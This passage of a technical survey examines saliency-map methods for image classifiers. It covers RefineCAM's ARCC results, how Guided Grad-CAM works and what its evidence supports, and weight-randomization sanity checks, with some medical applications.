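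The paper tests ARCC on a synthetic dataset where the correct heatmap is known. Each image contains a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, with a random colour, size, angle and position, on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes use the same range of backgrounds, so the background cannot help the network. The tested networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have relied on the shapes. The paper therefore treats the shape's pixels as the correct heatmap and measures a method's true quality by how closely its heatmap matches them. Among the tested metrics, ARCC correlated best with that quality. On FunnyBirds, another synthetic dataset, which shows birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

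With this design, highlighting the background is always wrong, which can't be guaranteed with ordinary photographs. But not every pixel of the shape necessarily matters, since a network might tell a square from a circle by a single corner. More surprisingly, the paper scores the original methods on this dataset but reports no result for RefineCAM. That result would have tested RefineCAM's fine detail directly, without relying on ARCC.

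### Results on 1,000 ImageNet images

The table gives the average ARCC at the shallowest chosen layer, before and after refinement. Swin-Tiny is a transformer, which relies on attention between image patches instead of convolutions. Shapley-CAM bases its weights on the Shapley value. Guided Grad-CAM itself multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level picture.

| | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
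|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| Shapley-CAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

Refinement helps in 13 of the 20 cases, so the abstract's claim that RefineCAM "consistently outperforms existing methods" is too strong. It does not help four of the five methods on Swin-Tiny, or Guided Grad-CAM on any of the four networks. A poor map at one layer could explain the failures on Swin-Tiny. Guided Grad-CAM maps are already sparse, so multiplying several of them probably leaves very few pixels. DeepLift scores 0.54 on VGG-11, which is better than every map in the table. It compares the network's activations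 with those for a reference input and does not use a target layer.

The scores also vary between images, with a standard deviation of around 0.3. Averaging over 1,000 images reduces the uncertainty in each mean to about 0.01, so the rise from 0.37 to 0.51 is not due to chance, but LayerCAM's rise from 0.28 to 0.29 could be. On a single photograph, the refined map may easily score worse than the original.

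As with FG-CAM, the biggest problem is the baseline. The numbers on the left of each arrow come from raw shallow maps, which are known to be poor. The refined map includes the last layer's map as a factor, so it should beat the shallow maps whenever that map is good. The paper gives no ARCC score for the last layer alone, so the table can't show that RefineCAM improves on the usual heatmap.

Part of the gain may also come from contrast alone. If four layers gave exactly the same map, their product would be that map to the fourth power. The ranking of the pixels would not change, but the highlighted area would look smaller and tidier, and the map's complexity would fall. In the paper, the reverse operation, taking the eighth root of a Grad-CAM++ map, lowered its ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63 and left its ROAD at 0.71. A fair comparison would therefore include the last layer's map raised to a similar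 power.

The same issue affects the paper's comparison of ways to combine the layers. On 100 images, multiplying LayerCAM maps scored 0.74, and taking their geometric mean scored 0.70. The geometric mean is a root of the product, so both rank the pixels identically and must have the same ROAD score. The difference can come only from coherency and complexity, which undercuts the paper's suggestion that multiplication filters noise better. Scores of 0.74 and 0.70 are also far above those in the main table, where refined LayerCAM averages 0.44 over the four networks. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which is too large to come from the choice of images alone.

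### Detail from the network or from the photograph

A crisp pattern inside the deep region may show what the network used, or it may be image texture that happened to lie there. Englebert and colleagues show an X-ray in which Poly-CAM picks out bone fragments and breaks in the bone's surface, where an ordinary map gives a large blob. They suggest this detail could help a physician. In another X-ray, however, the same kind of network labelled an unbroken bone as abnormal, apparently because of the plaster cast. A sharply outlined fracture therefore does not prove that the network relied on the fracture. Sixt and colleagues raise a related doubt about methods that, like FG-CAM, replace the gradient with their own rule, because such methods mostly highlight contours, while earlier research found that convolutional networks depend more on texture than on shape.

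Insertion and deletion, as Englebert and colleagues ran them, can't settle the matter because deleted pixels are replaced with a slightly blurred copy of the image. Blurring hardly changes pixels in smooth areas but greatly changes pixels on edges, so a map that ranks edges first damages the image faster, whether or not it reflects anything about the network. This effect could explain the small gains that Poly-CAM makes at finer grids.

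Two controls could test what the shallow map contributes. The first would replace it with the output of a plain edge detector, multiplied by the same deep map. If the scores stayed the same, the shallow layers would have added nothing specific to the network. The second would shuffle the fine values within each deep cell, which removes the detail but keeps the coarse map. A drop in the score would mean that the detail matters, but only the edge detector comparison could show whether it matters for more than its edges. None of the three papers reports either control.

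The randomization evidence is weak as well. Englebert and colleagues ran the cascading test on VGG-16 and concluded that all versions of Poly-CAM pass. The maps lost their focus on the class soon after the test randomized the first classifying layer, and they lost more features as it moved down the network. But the results are only pictures, with no measurements, and Adebayo and colleagues' bird photograph shows how unreliable visual judgment can be here. Even a large change would not validate the detail, because the deep map could change while the pattern inside each region stayed the same. To test the detail, the evaluator would have to compare the maps within each cell of the deep map.

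Neither Qiu and colleagues nor *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* reports a randomization test. The omission matters most for RefineCAM with LayerCAM maps, because RefineCAM relies on the deepest map to locate the class, and LayerCAM's deepest map hardly changed on the brain scans when the classifying layer was randomized. The product may therefore be sharp and well placed on photographs of a single object but look much the same for every class.

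## Guided Grad-CAM: multiplying the map by guided backpropagation

Guided Grad-CAM takes its detail from the pixels instead of a shallow layer. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as Grad-CAM because a coarse heatmap could show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lay on the cat, but not why the network had chosen that kind of cat. They multiplied the heatmap by a sharp image from *guided backpropagation*, which sends the gradient of the class score back to the pixels and discards negative gradients on the way.

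### Three ways back through a ReLU

On the backward pass, each ReLU receives a signal $R$ from the layer above, and a rule determines what the ReLU passes on. Let $x$ be the ReLU's input on the forward pass.

- The plain gradient passes $R$ on where $x$ is positive.
- *Deconvolution* passes $R$ on where $R$ itself is positive, and ignores $x$.
- Guided backpropagation passes $R$ on only where both are positive.

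*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives the rules in a form equivalent to

$$\mathbb{1}[x>0]\,R, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(R), \qquad \mathbb{1}[x>0]\,\mathrm{ReLU}(R)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[x>0]$ is 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Here are the results for four units:

| Unit | Input $x$ | Signal $R$ | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
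| A | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one pixel feeds these units with weights of 1, 2, 2 and 1. The plain gradient for the pixel is 5 × 1 − 3 × 2 = −1, so brightening it slightly would lower the class score. Deconvolution gives 5 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 13, and guided backpropagation gives 5. The guided value has the wrong sign because guided backpropagation dropped the negative signal through unit C. In a deep network, the same rule is applied at every ReLU.

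Plain backpropagation, deconvolution and guided backpropagation differ only at the ReLU, as *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed for the first two. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced deconvolution to show which input pattern activated a chosen unit. Deconvolution works best with max pooling because it reuses the recorded positions of the largest values. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a network without max pooling, and deconvolution gave no recognizable pictures for its higher layers. Guided backpropagation, which combines the ReLU rules of the other two methods, gave sharp pictures. Springenberg and colleagues note that neither deconvolution nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

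Springenberg and colleagues also wanted to see what activates a single unit. Discarding negative signals suits that purpose because they come from neurons that reduce the unit's activation. When the backward pass starts from a class score instead, the same step discards evidence against the class.

### The algorithm

Guided Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and two backward passes:

1. Run the photograph through the network and choose a class $c$.
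2. Run an ordinary backward pass from the class score to the last convolutional layer, and compute the Grad-CAM map $L^c$.
3. Enlarge $L^c$ to the size of the photograph with bilinear interpolation.
4. Run a second backward pass from the class score to the pixels, using the guided rule at the ReLUs. This gives a picture $G^c$ with a value for each pixel and colour.
5. Multiply the two at every pixel, using the same heatmap value for all three colours:

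$$M^c = \mathrm{UP}(L^c) \odot G^c$$

6. Normalize the result for display.

The product can be negative, because the first convolution has negative weights and no ReLU comes before it. Some implementations rescale from the lowest value to the highest, which usually leaves the empty background grey. Others take absolute values, which makes it black. For plain gradients, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes taking the largest absolute value among the three colour channels, and the same step works here.

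The first backward pass should use the true gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues separately tested computing Grad-CAM's gradients with the guided rule, without multiplying the map by guided backpropagation. Localization error on ImageNet fell slightly, from 59.65% to 59.14%, but the example maps separated the classes less well. The error rate would hardly reflect this weaker separation, since most ImageNet images contain one class. With the deconvolution rule, the error rose to 83.95%.

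A user can make this change accidentally by leaving the guided rule on for both passes. In VGG-16, it would affect the two ReLUs between the last convolution and the class score. It would change nothing at the output of a ResNet's last stage, because no ReLU lies between that layer and the score.

"Guided backpropagation" can also refer to two slightly different procedures, because the rule can be applied at every ReLU or only at those in the convolutional layers. The CLEVR-XAI experiments included both.

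### Class from one factor, detail from the other

Nearly all the difference between classes in Guided Grad-CAM comes from the Grad-CAM map. Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave very similar pictures for the cat and the dog in one photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, used VGG-16 on an image of a tabby cat and got almost the same picture for every class score they tried. If the guided backpropagation map $G$ is the same for two classes, their Guided Grad-CAM maps differ at each pixel only by the ratio of the two Grad-CAM maps, which changes gradually across the image.

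For example, suppose the guided picture is 0.9 on a dark stripe and 0.1 on the fur beside it. If the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" is 0.8 at both pixels, the products are 0.72 and 0.08. If the map for another breed of cat is 0.2 at both, the products are 0.18 and 0.02. The stripe is nine times as bright as the fur in each case, and normalizing can remove the difference in overall brightness. Guided Grad-CAM can therefore separate a cat from the dog next to it, but it can't show which features separate two breeds of cat.

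This weakens one of the paper's examples. Selvaraju and colleagues note that their "tiger cat" picture highlights the stripes, which matter for recognizing that kind of cat. But the guided picture for "boxer" looks very similar, so the stripes probably appear there too, and the multiplication removes them only because Grad-CAM places the dog elsewhere. Seeing the stripes in the product is therefore not good evidence that the network used them, though it may well have.

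Guided Grad-CAM keeps the coarse map's location errors, as do the products in the previous section. If Grad-CAM misses a small tumour, the tumour stays dark in the combined image even when guided backpropagation outlines it clearly.

### The original evidence

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and one comparison with occlusion maps. All three used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007.

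| | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who named the right class | 44.44% | – | 61.23% |
| Trust in VGG-16 over AlexNet (−2 to 2) | 1.00 | – | 1.27 |
| Rank correlation with occlusion maps | 0.168 | 0.254 | 0.261 |

The first study used photographs with exactly two labelled categories, and pictures were made for 90 image-category pairs from VGG-16 and AlexNet. The 43 workers saw one picture at a time and chose which of the two categories it depicted. Each picture received nine ratings. With guided backpropagation alone, workers scored about 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the pictures gave them no useful information about the class. Multiplying by Grad-CAM raised the score by almost 17 points, though workers still got nearly four in ten wrong. Deconvolution rose from 53.33% to 61.23% when it was also multiplied by Grad-CAM. Guided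 Grad-CAM therefore had no advantage over the deconvolution version here, and the team preferred it because its pictures had less noise and fewer artifacts.

The second study asked 54 workers which of two networks seemed more reliable. Each worker saw a picture from VGG-16 and one from AlexNet for the same photograph, which both networks had classified correctly. A score of 1 means VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable, and 2 means it seemed clearly more reliable. VGG-16 was the better classifier, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against AlexNet's 69.20, so Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the pictures help people trust the right model.

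The workers may simply have preferred the better-looking pictures. AlexNet's first layer uses large filters that move four pixels at a time, while VGG-16's small filters move one pixel at a time, so their guided pictures may differ in quality for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Guided backpropagation alone scored 1.00, even though its pictures don't convey the class. A fairer test would compare two networks with the same architecture but different accuracy.

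The two studies show that Grad-CAM adds class information to guided backpropagation. They didn't include plain Grad-CAM, so they can't show that guided backpropagation adds anything useful to it.

The occlusion test does include that comparison. The team covered patches of each photograph, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting map with each method's map. Averaged over 2,510 images, multiplying by the guided picture raised Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the occlusion maps only from 0.254 to 0.261. Nearly all of the product's agreement with the occlusion maps therefore comes from the heatmap. Both correlations are low, and even the higher one accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the ranks.

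However, an occlusion map is a poor test of fine detail. Selvaraju and colleagues compared patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 × 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. A patch that size covers the area of almost five cells on VGG-16's last grid, so a map made with it is too coarse to test whether a method has picked out a stripe or a whisker. The small gain therefore doesn't show whether the fine detail is right.

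### Heart signals and brain scans

Medical researchers still use Guided Grad-CAM for its higher resolution. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), a paper on explaining medical image classifiers, presents guided backpropagation as the way to deal with Grad-CAM's low-resolution maps.

Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals*, applied guided Grad-CAM to a heart condition in which an extra electrical pathway links the upper and lower chambers. Their network predicts which of 24 regions contains the pathway, and was correct in 94.12% of test cases. They trained it on simulated electrocardiograms from a computer model of one person's heart. They arranged each recording's 12 voltage traces, called leads, as the columns of an image whose 200 rows are time steps.

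All the convolutions in this network have a stride of 1, so the Grad-CAM map has the same size as the input. Even so, Grad-CAM highlighted broad areas across several leads, while Guided Grad-CAM picked out narrow parts of the signal. Grad-CAM maps can therefore look blurred for reasons other than a coarse grid.

To find out which leads mattered most, the team added up the absolute values of the Guided Grad-CAM maps over time and over all correctly classified recordings of a class. The importance of lead $l$ is its share of the total:

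$$LI_l = \frac{\sum_{\text{recordings}} \sum_t |M_{tl}|}{\sum_{l'} \sum_{\text{recordings}} \sum_t |M_{tl'}|}$$

Lead V2 ranked first for pathways on both sides of the heart, followed by V1 on the right and by aVR and aVL on the left. The preprint *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) used an earlier version of the network and reported the order V2, aVF, V1 and aVL. The ranking also varied with the order in which the team arranged the leads as columns, an order that has no medical meaning.

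The result for V2 is the most credible because it appeared in both versions and an independent study of the same simulated data also found V2 the most sensitive lead. The lower ranks seem to reflect a particular network rather than the heart. Ragonesi and colleagues call their findings preliminary, since all the data come from one person's anatomy.

Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies*, used Guided Grad-CAM on a three-dimensional network that predicts brain pathologies from MRI scans. They averaged the maps over a group of people, which keeps only the detail that lines up from one brain to the next. They also ran five other explanation methods and found that, with some exceptions, the methods did not agree strongly on which regions mattered. The network they explained was weaker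 than their best model, which combined scans with clinical and genetic data. They did not explain the best model because they could not cleanly separate the contributions of its two branches.

Sharp pictures are a particular risk in neuroimaging because a plausible anatomical outline can look like confirmation. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) cautions that guided backpropagation maps don't depend on the weights of the higher layers.

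### Networks without ReLU

Ragonesi and colleagues' formula applies the guided rule at ReLU layers and the plain gradient everywhere else, so guided backpropagation is just the plain gradient in a network with no ReLUs. Many newer networks don't use ReLU. EfficientNet uses SiLU, and ConvNeXt and most vision transformers use GELU. Both are smooth activation functions that let some negative values through.

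Code that searches for ReLU modules finds nothing to change in these networks and may return the plain gradient without a warning. The ARCC scores for Guided Grad-CAM on Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny, which both use GELU, may therefore be scores for Grad-CAM multiplied by a plain gradient. The same problem can occur in a ReLU network if its code calls ReLU as a function instead of defining it as a module.

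Extending the rule to other activation functions is possible but not straightforward. Nie and colleagues write all three rules in the form

$$T = h(R)\,g'(x)$$

where $T$ is the signal passed on. For guided backpropagation, $h$ is a ReLU that removes negative signals, and $g'$ is the slope of the network's own ReLU. A user could replace $g'$ with the slope of SiLU. But that slope is negative for inputs below about −1.28, so a positive signal could come out negative, which the guided rule is supposed to prevent.

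You can check whether the guided backpropagation rule is working by computing the plain gradient for the same image and class. If the plain and guided gradients are identical, the code probably never applied the rule.

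## How far Guided Grad-CAM depends on the model's weights

Guided backpropagation supplies the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM, and it produces nearly the same detail when the network's top layers contain random weights. Adebayo and colleagues reported this in 2018 and listed Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that fail their weight randomization test. Later researchers found a bug in the experiment and raised good objections to the test, but they also worked out why the detail stays the same.

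### Randomizing Inception v3 and smaller networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They randomized Inception v3 in 17 steps, from the classifying layer down to the input, resetting the filter weights, biases and batch normalization values of each block. They also ran the independent version of the test.

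Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps showed "no change regardless of model degradation" on every network and dataset. They also barely changed when only a single layer was randomized. Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps of a hand X-ray from two copies of a network that estimates a child's bone age, one trained and one completely random.

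One similarity measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), was misleading for Grad-CAM, which scored about as high as guided backpropagation although its maps had clearly changed. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are smooth. SSIM compares small windows, here 5 pixels wide, and adds small constants to avoid dividing by zero. A cell of Inception v3's last grid is about 37 pixels wide, so the enlarged map barely varies within a window. Where the original and changed maps are both almost flat and have similar values, the constants dominate and the score is close to 1.

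Cosine similarity can have the same problem. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on a transformer for medical images, reports a smooth map that still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after all the weights were randomized. The overlap between the two maps' top 10% of patches was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

Rank correlations support the conclusion that Grad-CAM depends on the model's weights. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, the correlation between Grad-CAM maps fell to 0.39 when only the classifier had random weights, and to between 0.15 and 0.18 once the middle and early blocks did too. *AgroVisNet* (2026), also on plant diseases, shows Grad-CAM maps turning into a nearly uniform field that no longer matched the leaf.

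Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. Its gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Its guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a reader could easily have taken them for sensible explanations.

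### A bug in the original experiment

Sixt and colleagues got different guided backpropagation maps when they repeated the experiment, and they confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical for early layers. The claim that these maps never change is therefore wrong. The bug may also have affected the X-ray comparison.

Sixt and colleagues' tests on VGG-16 confirmed the result for the top layers. Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same when the last layer was random, and the SSIM remained close to 1 even when some of the convolutional layers were random too. ResNet-50 gave a similar result. Sixt and colleagues did not retest Guided Grad-CAM, so its behaviour has to be inferred from its two factors.

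### Why positive signals redraw the photograph

Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation roughly reproduces its input in a random network with one convolutional layer and a ReLU, followed by a fully connected layer that gives the class scores.

Suppose an image patch has two values, $y = (1, 0)$, and a layer has the four filters $(2, 1)$, $(2, -1)$, $(-2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$. A filter fires if its dot product with the patch is positive, so only the first two fire. The average of all four filters is zero, but the average of the two that fire is $(2, 0)$, which is a multiple of the patch. The filters contain no information about this patch, so the match comes from the ReLU, which selects the filters that point in roughly the same direction as the patch.

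The general case works the same way. Let every weight of a filter $w$ be an independent normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. Split the filter into a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it:

$$w = a\,\frac{y}{\|y\|} + w_\perp$$

The filter fires when $a$ is positive. For normal weights, $w_\perp$ is independent of $a$ and has mean zero, so it averages out among the filters that fire. Only the part along the patch remains:

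$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\,w\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(a, 0)\big]\frac{y}{\|y\|} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

The backward pass multiplies each firing filter by the signal $v$ from the layer above, which in this network is a random weight with mean zero. The plain gradient uses $v$ as it is, so positive and negative terms cancel and the result looks like noise. Guided backpropagation uses $\max(v, 0)$, whose average is positive, so the terms add up to a multiple of the patch. Deconvolution ignores which filters fired, so its average is zero unless max pooling restores that information.

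Adding up all the overlapping patches gives

$$G(x) \propto \sum_j D_j^\top \frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|}$$

where $D_j^\top$ puts patch $j$ back in its place. If all the patches have the same length $\|y_j\|$, and the borders of the image are ignored, this sum is proportional to the photograph $x$. In a real photograph the lengths differ, so dark patches come out relatively brighter than they were.

The theorem also assumes a large number of filters. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error in the average below 0.1. Small filters matter because they have few values to average. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognizable image of a cat, while a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. On a smaller version of the image, even 70,000 hidden units did worse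 than 64 convolutional filters.

Depth makes little difference, because the signals that reach the first layer of a deep random network are still roughly normally distributed with mean zero. A VGG-16 with completely random weights reproduced every fine detail of the photograph.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, showed that the weights need not be normally distributed, as long as a filter is equally likely to point in any direction. They confirmed this with weights spread over a ring, which gave about as close a match to the photograph as normally distributed weights did. Drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which favours some directions, gave a worse match.

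### What training changes

The proof does not cover trained networks, whose filters point in particular directions. Nie and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation through a trained network recovers only part of the input image. Many trained first-layer filters respond to edges, so a patch of plain wall activates few of them and mostly disappears from the recovered image. Later convolutions remove more patches.

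One test used VGG-16 with trained weights up to a chosen layer and random weights in the rest. Loading trained weights into more of the convolutional layers, up to the first convolution of the fifth stage, removed more of the background from the Guided Grad-CAM image. Loading the remaining layers, including all the fully connected ones, made almost no further difference.

They also randomized one layer at a time and kept the rest trained. Randomizing the first convolution made the picture blurry. Randomizing a convolution in the third stage gave a clean picture with much of the background still visible, and randomizing one in the fifth stage gave a clean picture without the background. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on learned weights, mostly those of the earlier convolutions. The fully connected layers, which decide between the classes, have very little effect.

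Nie and colleagues explain this last point less convincingly. They plotted the weights entering two units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found very similar histograms. They conclude that every unit in the layer sends back almost the same picture, so any positive mixture of units does too. But units with the same histogram can have different weights. For example, the weights 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 have the same histogram but give the most weight to different inputs.

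Their measurements are better evidence. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random and compared their maps. In the trained VGG-16, the average distance between the maps was much smaller for guided backpropagation than for the plain gradient. Some of the gradient's larger distance may be noise, but the guided maps for the two classes were nearly the same.

### How later layers lose their influence

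Sixt and colleagues measured how much of the signal from the top layers remains after the backward pass. They replaced the signal at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors and sent both back to the input. They then compared the results by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern. They repeated this for 200 images on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network.

For guided backpropagation and most of the other modified methods, the similarity reached at least 0.99, so the pattern at the pixels is almost the same regardless of the signal from the top layers. The plain gradient keeps different signals distinct because positive and negative signals can cancel.

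A rough calculation shows how ReLUs can make unrelated signals similar. Two unrelated random signals have a cosine similarity of about 0. A ReLU leaves both with only zeros and positive numbers, which raises their similarity to $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. If the next three layers have random weights and the same rule applies at each one, the similarity rises to 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68.

FG-CAM's rule loses class information in a similar way to guided backpropagation, but the proof for FG-CAM's rule does not apply to guided backpropagation. The proof requires the backward pass to be a fixed chain of non-negative matrices, while guided backpropagation also uses negative weights and then removes negative signals. For guided backpropagation, Sixt and colleagues rely on Nie and colleagues' analysis.

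Zheng and colleagues removed most of the weights in the top layers of VGG-16 instead of randomizing them. In a fully connected layer they kept 0.25% of the inputs, and in a convolution they kept only the first row and column of each filter. The guided pictures then lost much of their content, so damage to the top layers can change them strongly. They stay the same under randomization because a large set of random weights still contains enough filters on the right side of each patch.

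### What happens to the product

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a map that reacts to the top layers by one that mostly does not. For two pixels with Grad-CAM values $L_1$ and $L_2$ and guided values $G_1$ and $G_2$, the contrast in the product is

$$\frac{M_1}{M_2} = \frac{L_1}{L_2} \cdot \frac{G_1}{G_2}$$

Suppose two nearby pixels on a cat's face, one on a whisker and one beside it, have these values before and after the top layers are randomized:

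| | Grad-CAM | Guided | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisker, trained | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| Fur beside it, trained | 0.78 | 0.1 | 0.078 |
| Whisker, randomized | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 |
| Fur beside it, randomized | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.031 |

The whisker is 9.2 times as bright as the fur before randomization and 8.7 times as bright afterwards. It therefore looks almost as sharp as before, although Grad-CAM's values at the two pixels have fallen by more than half and their order has reversed.

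The contrast barely changes because Grad-CAM is smooth. When a 7 × 7 map is enlarged bilinearly to 224 pixels, neighbouring pixels in a row differ by at most 1/32 of the map's full range. The ratio between neighbouring values can become large only where Grad-CAM is close to zero. If randomization shifts Grad-CAM from the cat to the sofa, the whiskers vanish and the sofa's seams appear. The region therefore depends on the top layers, while the pattern inside it depends mainly on the photograph and the earlier convolutions. Sixt and colleagues saw the same split in the mixed propagation method described earlier.

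Adebayo and colleagues blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and ran the explanation methods on the result. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much like those for the full photograph.

This also suggests why the product could score high on a randomization test without any bug. Taking logarithms preserves ranks and turns the product into a sum. Suppose the logarithms of the guided values have three times the standard deviation of those of the Grad-CAM values, and the two are independent. If an unrelated Grad-CAM map replaces the old one while the guided picture stays fixed, the correlation between the old and new products on the log scale is still 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. This calculation leaves out pixels where Grad-CAM is zero, but it shows that the correlation for the whole picture can stay high even when the coarse map changes completely. A useful test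 would score the cell averages and the pattern inside each cell separately.

### Does the choice of images decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images used in the original sanity checks made guided backpropagation look worse than it is. An MNIST image contains only a digit on an empty background, so heatmaps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight the digit, which is also the correct region for the trained network. Photographs with one centred object can cause the same problem.

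In causal terms, the task affects both the trained network and the images used to test it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare trained and random networks on several tasks, including artificial ones in which the correct map differs from a map of everything in the image:

- In the first task, half of the digits lose their lower half, and the network has to tell whole digits from cut ones. The guided map of the trained network clearly differed from that of a random network.
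- In the second, some images contain a rectangle or a circle as well as a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Each network's guided map highlighted the object it needed.
- In the third, each image puts two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the first group of classes, which includes espresso, determines the label. After training, a ResNet-18's guided map was positive only on the espresso. Before that training, it covered both photographs.

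These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They are only pictures, without measurements, but they agree with Nie and colleagues' finding that trained convolutions filter out parts of the image. A network whose task doesn't involve the baboon can learn to suppress it in layers well before the classifying layer.

The tasks offer less support for Guided Grad-CAM's fine detail. The maps differ in which object they highlight, and Grad-CAM already provides that. The tasks do not test whether the lines inside the espresso cup match what the network used to recognize it, or whether the map would change if the user asked about another class that the network also has to recognize.

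### Should a good map change completely?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the model's weights are randomized. A method that returns random noise would score almost perfectly, because two noise images have nothing in common. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, so some of their good score may come from the noise.

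Their second objection is that randomizing the top layers of a network leaves much of it unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no classifier on top of them can use it, and a correct map should leave it dark both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units are given random weights, and one group's activations are ten times as strong as the other's. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

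Skip connections preserve even more of a network's original output when a layer is randomized. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution in the last stage of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A map that hardly changed was therefore reasonably accurate, because the network's output had hardly changed either.

These are good reasons not to expect a similarity of zero, but they don't fully explain why guided backpropagation's pictures persist when weights are randomized. No skip connection bypasses the classifying layer, so randomizing it changes the evidence for each class. Zheng and colleagues also tested the argument about strong activations by sending back signals from only the strongest 10% of activations, then from only the weakest 10% of nonzero ones. From the upper layers of VGG-16, the guided pictures were the same either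 way, so strong activations can't be the main reason the pictures persist.

Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient when they blurred the parts of the image that each map ranked highest. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. I give this result limited weight because blurring favours maps that highlight edges, as in the Poly-CAM tests, and the comparison did not include an edge detector.

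They recommend the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization changes the map at all. Guided backpropagation passes when the early convolutions are randomized, but nearly fails when the classifying layer is randomized.

### Revised tests and the conclusions that survive

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two changes to the test. The first, Smooth MPRT, averages over noisy samples so that noisy methods have less of an advantage. The second, Efficient MPRT, drops the comparison between maps and measures how much more complex the map becomes after the whole network is randomized.

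Guided backpropagation might do well on the second version of the test, because its images from a VGG-16 with random weights include background that is missing from those of the trained model. That result would confirm that the trained convolutions affect the image, but it wouldn't show whether the classifying layer does, since the test randomizes all the weights at once.

Papers from 2026 still use the randomization test but choose its measures more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026) replaces SSIM with rank correlation and edge directions because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one diagnostic among several. Maps from its own SplitLRP method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 were randomized, so newer methods can have this problem too. *Local Additive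 Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails the test.

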